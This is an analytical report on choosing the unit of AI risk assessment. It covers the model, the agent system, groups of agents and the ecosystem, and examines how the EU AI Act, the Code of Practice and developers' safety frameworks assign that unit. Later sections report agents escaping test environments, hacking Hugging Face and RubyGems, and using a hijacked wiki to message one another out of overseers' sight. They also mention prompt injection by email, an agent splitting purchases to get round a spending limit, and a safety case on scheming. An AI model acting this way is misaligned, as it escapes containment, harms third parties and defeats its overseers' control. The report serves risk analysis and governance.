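# Choosing what to assess for AI risk: the model, the agent system or the ecosystem

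## The possible units of assessment and what a boundary does

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Developers, companies that buy AI systems, regulators and independent testers do it both before a system goes into use and while it runs. AI agents have made this harder. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending email, running code or paying bills, with little human supervision. Its parts often come from several makers, and it deals with people and programs that none of those makers control. Anyone assessing an agent's risk therefore has to decide first what the assessment will cover.

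The unit of analysis is the thing whose risk the assessor judges. The boundary separates what the assessor examines from what the assessor takes as given.

In an invented example, a manufacturer of water pumps uses an agent to buy spare parts. The company rents the underlying model from another firm, the model developer. The company's own engineers wrote the software around the model and connected it to an email account, a web browser and a payment service. The agent may spend up to €5,000 on an order by itself, and a clerk in the finance department has to approve anything larger. It negotiates by email with suppliers, several of which use agents of their own. The company has two more agents. One tracks the stock and tells the purchasing agent what to order, and the other checks invoices against orders.

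### Four things one could assess

The smallest unit is the model, meaning the trained weights, a very large set of numbers that turn inputs into outputs only when software runs them. In an agent, that software is called the harness, or scaffold, and it gives the model prompts, tools, memory and repeated turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude developer Anthropic, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. The guide distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that sets the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Readers of test results need both terms because a model's score on a task with many steps depends partly on the agent harness used.

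The next unit is the agent system, which is a model with its harness, tools, permissions, safeguards and human oversight, as deployed for a purpose. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gave a narrower description in a request for public comment, describing agent systems as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. That description leaves out the clerk, who may entirely determine whether €20,000 leaves the pump company's account. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safety by design, is closer to the wider definition because it includes weaknesses in permissions and oversight among system-level failures, as well as those in scaffold and infrastructure.

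An agent group is several agents run by one organisation that exchange messages or share resources, like the pump company's three agents. An ecosystem consists of agents run by different organisations that affect one another, together with the people and infrastructure they depend on. Ecosystem harms are those that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats as systemic, meaning events that damage the whole system or a large part of it and that emerge from the interaction of more than one agent. This sense of "systemic" comes from finance, and the EU AI Act gives "systemic risk" its own legal meaning.

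Most writers use three units, the model, the system and the ecosystem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts protective measures into those for data, model, system and ecosystem, with no separate category for groups of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, provides a reason to add one. It distinguishes agents under common governance, where one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed, from agents of separate organisations, which may lack shared protocols and may work against each other.

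The pump company's three agents need their own category, between "system" and "ecosystem". They can fail through interaction, as an ecosystem can, but one company owns them and can reconfigure them or switch them off. An assessor who classes them as a "system" may test each agent in turn and add up the passes, but Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Classing them as an "ecosystem" wrongly treats them as beyond anyone's control.

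The vocabulary is not settled. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025), an opinion piece, uses "ecosystem" for the institution that deploys a model, including its incentives, infrastructure and legal environment. Much of that falls inside the agent system as defined above. Comparing two assessments therefore requires checking how each author defines the term.

The units also nest. In the design that *AI Safety* describes, a model or agent with its safeguards can become a component in the assessment one level up. Nothing in the technology itself determines where the boundary goes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation and other industries, defines a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives.

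### Risk as a list of scenarios

To see what the line does to a result, one needs a definition of risk with separate parts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the standard one. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

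R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

For the pump company, the list might include a payment to a fraudster, an order for the wrong part and a contract that the agent had no authority to accept. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds a less obvious entry, the supply-chain attack, in which someone plants a malicious tool or plug-in that agents then use.

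Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. Suppose the pump company faces a one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing €10 million. Multiplication gives €1,000 for both, though the first loss would be a nuisance and the second could close the company. They preferred to keep a list of scenarios, each with its probability *and* its consequence. The list matters for choosing a unit because a single score doesn't show which scenarios went into it.

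Their definition also makes risk depend on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, the model developer may know of a flaw in the model that the pump company has never heard of, while the company knows that its payment service does not check bank details. Their lists of risks will therefore differ, even if both are honest.

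### Examined, assumed or ignored

A harm usually has several causes. For the pump company to pay a fraudster, someone has to send a convincing email, the model has to act on it, the payment service has to accept the account number and, for a large sum, the clerk has to approve the payment. Drawing a boundary sorts these causes into three groups. The assessor examines some by testing or varying them. For others, the assessor writes down a claim on which the result depends, called a boundary assumption. The assessor ignores the rest, often without noticing.

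An assumed cause leaves the result conditional. If A is the assumption, the probability of a scenario is

P(s) = P(s | A) · P(A) + P(s | not A) · P(not A)

and the assessor has measured only the first factor, P(s | A). Say that the agent system pays a large fraudulent invoice once in 10,000 orders as long as the clerk reads every request, and once in 100 when the clerk approves without reading. If the clerk fails to read one request in ten, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 11 in 10,000. The reported figure is too low by a factor of eleven, and no test was faulty. (These numbers are as invented as the company.) A reader who can see the assumption can at least ask about the clerk.

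Ignoring a cause is worse, because the scenarios that depend on it are never listed. Critics had made this complaint about a well-known study of reactor safety, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody had thought of, with its own probability. Part of the evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has happened yet. This is some evidence for a nuclear plant that has run for decades, but it is much weaker for an agent deployed last spring on a model its developer has since replaced.

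The table sets out how the sorting falls for the purchasing agent.

| Unit | Examined | Assumed | A harm the assessor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the model can do and tends to do, such as obeying instructions hidden in an email or inventing figures in a negotiation | The harness, the tools, the €5,000 limit, the clerk | The payment service accepts new bank details unchecked, and a forged email diverts a genuine payment |
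| Agent system | Model, harness, tools, limit and clerk working together | Correct requests from the stock agent, ordinary suppliers, an unchanged model | The stock agent asks for ten times too many seals, the purchasing agent buys them, and the invoice agent finds that invoice and order agree |
| Agent group | Messages among the three agents, the errors they pass on, the flaws they share | The behaviour of suppliers' agents and of other buyers' agents | Agents at dozens of buyers react to one rumour of a shortage by ordering at once, and prices jump |
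| Ecosystem | The effect of many buyers' and suppliers' agents on prices, stocks and one another | A simplified stand-in for each company's agent and controls | The pump company's limit applies per order, and its agent splits a €20,000 purchase into five |

The last row is there because the widest unit is not necessarily the safest choice, though it can look that way. An assessor who studies hundreds of agents at once has to simplify each of them, and so misses details such as a gap in one company's spending rules.

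A boundary assumption is more reliable when the thing outside the boundary is stable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) collects evidence that assumptions about the harness need care, including a study of 750 tasks for agents with physical bodies, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The model can also change when somebody else owns it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons older assurance methods break down. The pump company's boundary assumption should therefore name the version of the model, and the company should treat a new version as a reason to reassess.

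Published assessments do not always specify the boundary of what they assess. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

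The omission affected the argument. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm. The reviewers responded with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The code used no stealth, but it had access to a privileged pathway and ordinary controls failed. Both conditions concern the system around a model, not the model itself. However, the reviewers worked from the public paper with little contact with its writers, and could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or had meant it as a research exercise.

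### Scoping comes before measuring

Risk managers in other fields have a set step for this decision. *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 31000, puts "scope, context and criteria" before risk assessment, which consists of risk identification, analysis and evaluation. Because organisations can manage risk at the level of a strategy, a programme or a single project, ISO asks them to be clear about which one they are considering. The matters to settle include the decisions to be made, the time and place, specific inclusions and exclusions, suitable techniques, responsibilities, and relations to other projects.

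There are practical reasons for this order. The unit determines which tests are worth running, since the pump company will learn nothing about its payment service from a thousand prompts to the bare model. It also determines what the threshold for acceptable risk applies to. One fraudulent payment a year is a different level of risk for one company than across all of the model developer's customers. And an assessor who picks the boundary after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the results look best.

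Two later clauses guard against using the scope as an excuse to ignore risks. ISO says organisations should identify risks whether or not the sources are under their control, so the pump company should list its suppliers' agents even though it cannot test them. Organisations should also document the assumptions and exclusions behind an analysis and pass them on to decision makers. The process is iterative, and a surprising result may lead the assessor to change the boundary.

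ISO does not supply a way to set the boundary of a system made of other firms' parts. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on boundaries for modular or vendor-integrated AI, and no standard way to list its dependencies or record who is responsible for each interface. They write that this creates blind spots where the parts join. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of system and organisational safety are uncommon in AI, although evaluations of individual systems may miss risks that emerge downstream.

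### Who has to act

As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing the boundary around the parts over which the system's designers have some control. For example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind, so they work on preventing the release. Their analysis still assumes that the wind is blowing towards the city, because Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside. The pump company can likewise assume that a supplier's agent sends false figures. This is consistent with ISO's requirement to list risks from uncontrolled sources, and it is usually better than assuming that suppliers will behave normally.

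The rule also shows why the choice of unit affects who is responsible for acting on a finding. A finding is useful to whoever can change what is inside the boundary. If the unit is the model, that is the model developer, which can retrain it, while the pump company can only complain or switch to another model. If the unit is the agent system, the pump company is responsible, and it can lower the spending limit or make the payment service verify new bank details. The pump company is also responsible for the agent group, though possibly nobody there has taken on that job yet. If the warehouse runs the stock agent and finance runs the invoice agent, someone above both departments has to be responsible for what passes between the agents.

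The same harm often fits more than one unit of assessment. Terren describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, and he blames a deployment without meaningful oversight. But he also says the tool inherited the bias from past hiring decisions, and someone assessing the model could have found it. The developer and the deployer each have a reason to favour the boundary that makes the other responsible for the repair, which is another argument for setting the boundary before the results come in. Legal duties follow their own categories and may fall on yet another party.

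An assessment of the ecosystem may have no one to report its findings to. When dozens of buyers' agents order at once on a false rumour, every agent may be within its limits and every company may have done its assessment properly. The pump company can delay its orders, but it would run out of seals if the rumour were true. A supplier can ration its stock. A regulator or an industry body could set rules for all of them, if it has the authority and if someone has paid for an assessment of the ecosystem.

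## Which unit the EU AI Act assigns

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts legal duties on the makers and users of AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which correspond roughly to the agent system and the model. The Act has no category for an agent group or an ecosystem, and it doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, calls this deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture.

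### AI systems and general-purpose models

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent meets every part of this definition, according to Nannini and colleagues. The provider's duties depend on the agent's intended purpose. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. It classes other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, critical infrastructure and safety components of certain regulated products. Under Chapter III, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and make the system robust. Lighter disclosure duties apply to systems that interact directly with people or generate content.

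Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream systems. It has no single purpose by which to classify it. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the Act began as product-safety law for things with an intended purpose, and that legislators added the rules on models late, for a technology that did not fit that approach. Those rules, in Chapter V, require every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, comply with copyright law and inform the firms that build on it. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents.

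The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission treats training above 10²³ operations as a rough indication that a model able to generate language is general-purpose.

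National authorities generally enforce the rules on systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. A complaint about the pump company's purchasing agent and a complaint about the model inside it could therefore go to different offices, even if both concern the same forged invoice.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes models as components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act does not specify how to treat additions that fall short of a complete system. Hacker and Holweg classify document-retrieval tools as part of the system because these tools leave the model's weights unchanged. They treat an agent as a system for similar reasons, which would make the harness part of the system.

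### The purchasing agent under both sets of rules

In the running example, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The pump company is also a provider, because it built the model into a system and put that system into service. It is also the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the company had bought a finished agent from a software vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the pump company only the deployer. The Act defines deployers only for systems, so a model has none.

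The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because neither buying spare parts nor paying for them is a listed use. Nannini and colleagues include a similar agent in their table of agent types, a finance agent that checks invoices against orders and triggers payment. They link it to data protection law because it handles details of employees and vendors, but they classify it as high-risk under the AI Act only if it judges creditworthiness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

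As a result, Chapter III of the Act does not apply. That chapter would have required the pump company to assess its agent, tools, spending limit and clerk together. The company could lose €20,000 to a forged email without breaching any duty under the Act to assess that risk. It still has its own reasons to do the assessment, and other laws may require parts of it.

The prohibitions still apply, as they do to every AI system, and Article 50 still requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Hacker and Holweg read Article 50 narrowly. In their example, an agent that emails a restaurant need not disclose that it is an AI, because the reader is not conversing with it in real time. The pump company's agent negotiates, though, and might exchange ten emails with a salesperson, so disclosure would be safer.

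The dates also differ. The table shows them after the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The later dates come from *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an FAQ entry on the European Commission's AI Act help site.

| Applies from | Rules | Who has to act in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, on general-purpose models | The model developer |
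| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on disclosure | The pump company, where its agents deal directly with people |
| 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of high-risk system | Chapter III, on high-risk systems | Nobody, unless the company gives an agent a high-risk purpose |

Even a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants has more than a year before Chapter III applies to it. Until then, the Act may require only the model developer's assessment, and the developer may know nothing about the applicants.

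### Changing the model, the system or the purpose

Suppose the pump company connects its agent to a second payment service and raises the limit from €5,000 to €50,000. The possible loss grows tenfold, but the legal roles do not change, and the company remains the provider of a system. Hacker and Holweg report that neither the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 nor the legal literature treats prompts, retrieval, orchestration or tool calls as significant modifications of the model.

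To become the provider of a general-purpose model, the manufacturer would have to retrain the model with roughly a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over thirty times the amount at which a model starts to count as general-purpose. Fine-tuning the model on the manufacturer's old purchase orders uses far less. Hacker and Holweg would also test whether a modification significantly shifts the risk, which makes sense because a small amount of training can change behaviour that matters.

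A change of purpose has much larger legal effects. Say the pump company buys a general office agent from a vendor, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Article 25(1)(c) then turns the company from a deployer into the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor, which sold the agent for general use, does not become the provider of that system. The same can happen if a hospital uses a general agent for diagnosis, but there Article 25 conflicts with EU medical device law, which relies on the purpose the original manufacturer intended. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 has to override the medical device rule, because otherwise a deployer could move a general agent into medicine without triggering the high-risk rules.

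The new provider may be unable to do the assessment it must now do. Article 10 sets standards for training data, and the pump company has never seen the model's. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model developer to give firms that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties. But Article 25(2), which makes an earlier provider cooperate with the company that takes over its role, does not cover providers of general-purpose models, because negotiators removed them during the final talks on the law. Hacker and Holweg call compliance "almost impossible" in this position. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that agents worsen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The assessor therefore has to record some facts as boundary assumptions, even though another company could have supplied them.

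Agents also change without anyone deciding to change them, as they store memories, respond to feedback and adjust their plans. Under Article 3(23), a large enough change can count as a "substantial modification", but Nannini and colleagues see no settled line between that and the ordinary adaptation a provider expected. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They recommend starting with an inventory of all the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory would also help the pump company, even though its agent is not high-risk, because its losses would come from the agent's payments and emails.

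### The Commission's preliminary view

The Commission's FAQ entry confirms that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. The entry adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. Autonomy and tool use depend partly on the harness, so the harness can help move a model into a stricter legal class. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and leaves open whether the AI Office will develop further strategies for them.

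In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, put the emphasis slightly differently. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that she placed agents mainly under the rules on general-purpose AI *systems*, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. The label has little practical effect. Hacker and Holweg find no materially different duties for general-purpose systems than for other AI systems, because the extra duties in Chapter V apply to providers of models. The provider of a general-purpose agent may therefore have fewer duties than the provider of a narrow program for sorting job applications.

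### The Code of Practice and the model's surroundings

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains more detailed instructions on the boundary. Signing it is voluntary and gives model providers one way to comply with the Act. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

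Recital (b) limits the chapter to providers of such models and excludes AI systems. But in the same recital, signatories recognise that their assessment should also cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the design of the system around the model, any other programs that may incorporate it, and how much computing power it can use at run time. The stated reason is that these alter the model's effects, for example by making safeguards stronger or weaker.

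The glossary widens the unit further, because one model can have many versions, including some with different tools or safeguards. An assessment of systemic risk has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer therefore can't test a version without tools, find it harmless and leave out the version that browses the web and makes payments.

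Appendix 3.2 turns this into a rule for testing. Signatories have to draw out the model's abilities with a harness and tools that match both the expected use and what relevant attackers could manage. They base the expected use on the systems they plan or are considering for the model, and on how people already use similar models, if they know of that use and cannot rule it out for their own. If the pump company's model developer knows that its customers let agents pay invoices, it should include a payment tool when it tests for any systemic risk to which payments matter. It need not reproduce the pump company's spending limit, its clerk or its particular payment service.

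Under these provisions the developer still assesses the risk of the model, but it must examine the harness, at least in a representative form, rather than make assumptions about it. This removes one of the worst problems of testing a bare model. The developer still does not assess any customer's agent, so the pump company would be mistaken to treat the developer's results as an assessment of its own agent.

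A signatory must also document its boundary assumptions in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The report explains the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into systems. It also states the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. With a similar document for the scheming safety case described earlier, DeepMind's reviewers might have known whether "AI model" included the scaffold. However, signatories publish only a summary, and only where systemic risk makes publication necessary, so the pump company may never see the assumption it will violate.

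Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the report when they have reason to think that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power at run time, and material changes in how the model is used or built into systems. If the developer itself adds a payment tool, it must finish the new assessment before offering the tool on the market. If the pump company adds one, the developer may not hear of it, but a broad shift towards automatic payments among the developer's customers would be a reason to update. Providers of the most capable models also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

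Measure 3.5 has a similar limit. Developers that run AI systems on their own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. For systems run by others, the Code lists methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving log analysis. It would be hard to demand much more, since constant inspection of customers' agents would expose their business data. As a result, a developer will know its own assistant far better than the thousands of agents that other firms have built on the same model.

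Appendix 1.3 lists interactions between AI systems as a potential source of systemic risk, along with a model's access to other AI systems as tools and its tendency to collude, mis-coordinate or conflict with them. The safeguards in Measure 5.1 include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The measure gives these only as examples, so a signatory can choose other safeguards if they suit the risk. A single developer assesses all of this as a property of its own model.

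### Harm from many modest agents

The case in which agents at dozens of companies all order seals because of one false rumour is a useful test of whether these rules would give anyone a legal duty to look for harm from interacting agents. Research on that kind of harm comes later in the report.

Each buyer's agent is an AI system with an ordinary purpose, so Chapter III does not apply. If the agents run on small models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the models' developers will normally have no duty to assess systemic risk. Below 10²³ operations, they may have no duties under Chapter V. Hacker and Holweg expect this gap to widen as efficient small models become more capable.

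If all the agents run on one of the most advanced models, its developer does have to assess systemic risk, and the list of risk sources includes both the number of business users and interactions with other AI systems. But the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Ordering too many seals doesn't require such capabilities, since a much weaker model or a simple program with a rule about stock levels could do it. The Code also requires that the impact can spread "across the value chain". That chain runs from the developer to its customers, whereas a buying panic spreads from one customer to another. A lawyer could argue that a flaw all the agents inherited from one model does travel down the chain, but the risk would still not meet the requirement about capabilities.

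The acceptance test also focuses on the model. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as its propensities or an estimate of the risk. The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers do not suit. A developer could write a tier that included how often its agents collude, but the tier would also have to include capability, even though a shortage of seals may depend less on ability than on how many agents receive the same news.

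The Code does cover some harms from groups of agents. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment they were running in and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents acted as a group, but the harm was a cyberattack that used advanced abilities, and cyber offence is one of the Code's four named risks. The Code misses harm in which no single model is remarkable and the damage comes from the number of agents, their timing or the way they respond to each other.

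Leaving the definition narrow would keep a small regulator focused on the most dangerous models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon capture hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would also confirm that the duties do not cover the buying panic, which the AI Act does not assign to anyone else. If prices jumped, a financial or competition authority might step in under other laws, but probably after the event.

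### Models still in testing

In 2026, agents that caused trouble before they were sold also posed a problem for the Act's units. Several developers disclosed that models had broken out of tests and into real systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson nevertheless said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

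The Code supports the Commission on this point, because signatories commit to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report serious incidents over the same period. The doubts are about enforcement. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request that a provider recall a model, take it off the EU market or limit its availability there, but these powers assume the model is already on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act is product law built on concepts such as "placing on the market".

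Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees with the Commission on the law. He says that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations and require safeguards, but that it lacks political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed to a different weakness, which is that a provider facing a market restriction can answer that it has shut the model down and now uses another. This weakness follows from the choice of unit. If the regulator's finding is about one model, it lapses when that model is shut down, even though the test environment that failed to contain the agents may still be in use.

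The RubyGems case shows how hard it can be to establish even whether a duty existed. In May 2026 RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. In September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so to carry out harmless tasks and collect public information. It said it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

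Whether the provider should have reported the incident depends on how serious it was. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to a serious outcome. The model's provider therefore has to report something that happens to a system. This causes little trouble for a product in use, but in a training run, somebody first has to decide whether the model, its harness and its internet connection together legally count as an AI system. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents will not settle that question, because it covers high-risk systems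 and, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes, does not deal with models with systemic risk.

The Code sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline is probably five days if the researchers are right about RubyGems, but there may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is complete. The Commission has not said publicly that OpenAI broke the law.

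Another incident fits the Code even less well. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an agent-filled wiki does not fit cleanly under either security breaches or serious harm. An assessor of agent groups would still want to know about it, because it showed that agents could find a channel nobody had given them. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived.

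Informal contact worked better. According to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express), Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before they became public. OpenAI also formally reported the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. On this evidence, the Commission is right that developers have duties before release. Its broader claim that its powers are sufficient is untested for models that never reach the market.

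### A proposal to regulate the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg propose shifting oversight towards what they call the orchestration layer. Orchestration means coordinating several agents by splitting a job into tasks, choosing an agent for each, passing information between them, resolving conflicting outputs and stopping for human approval. A language model can do this itself. If the pump company put one agent in charge of the other three, an error by that agent could reach stock, purchasing and invoices within minutes.

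They examine whether the EU should add a chapter to the Act for "GPAI agents". It would cover base agents, which are general enough for many companies to build on, as they now build on models. One example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. This use matches none of the Act's high-risk categories. The model's developer has duties, but the firm that assembled the agent may have no duty to assess what its own additions make possible. Under the new chapter, that firm would become the provider of a general-purpose agent, with duties similar to those of model providers but adapted to cover issues such as safe tool use and limits on autonomy.

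The main argument for assessing the base agent is efficiency. If a thousand companies use the same base agent, its maker can examine the shared harness once instead of each company repeating the work. The harness can also add risks that an assessment of the model misses, and Chapter V may not cover an agent built on a small model.

Hacker and Holweg present the opposing view that most of the risk originates in the model, where the Act already deals with it. On this view, an agent applies the model's abilities and seldom creates new ones, so the existing rules on systems should be enough. This objection is strong for dangers that depend on what the model knows, such as help with weapons, but weaker for purchasing or installing updates, where permissions largely determine the damage. The study of embodied agents mentioned earlier also counts against it, because architecture affected safety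 more than the choice of model did, though results from a kitchen robot may not apply to a payment service.

Such a chapter would add to the Act something close to an assessment of the agent system, done by the firm that built it. It could also cover groups of agents where one firm supplies the agent that coordinates the rest. The pump company would still have to examine its own limits, its clerk and its payment service, because the maker of a base agent cannot know them. None of the assessments the proposal requires would cover the suppliers' agents, which no common orchestrator directs.

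## Which unit developers' safety frameworks and other official rules assign

A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will look for and respond to severe risks from its AI. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's rules on general-purpose models applied. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks too. All three cover risks of very large-scale harm, such as AI help with biological weapons, so they don't cover a forged invoice at the pump company. They still matter to the company because they influence which tests a model goes through before the company rents it.

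### Capability thresholds and safeguards

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Typically the developer tests a new model, compares the results with the threshold, and decides what protection the model needs.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. An AI system crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of these weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The other two thresholds concern sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research.

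For weapons, the threshold depends on what the model can do, but most of the safeguards are outside the model. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, payments to people who report ways round the protections, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic deliberately separated the threshold from the safeguards when it revised its safety framework in October 2024. Its term "AI Safety Level" had referred to both models and sets of protections, and has since referred only to protections. The revision also let safeguards vary with the deployment. A model open to the general public had to withstand intensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat its protections), while internal use required access controls and monitoring.

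OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that threshold if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies against such targets, given only a general goal.

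In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* specifies that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access". Model weights alone cannot probe a server, so even a threshold for "the model" depends on some harness. The developer gives the model enough tools to bring out its ability, attributes the result to the model, and then restricts who can use that ability.

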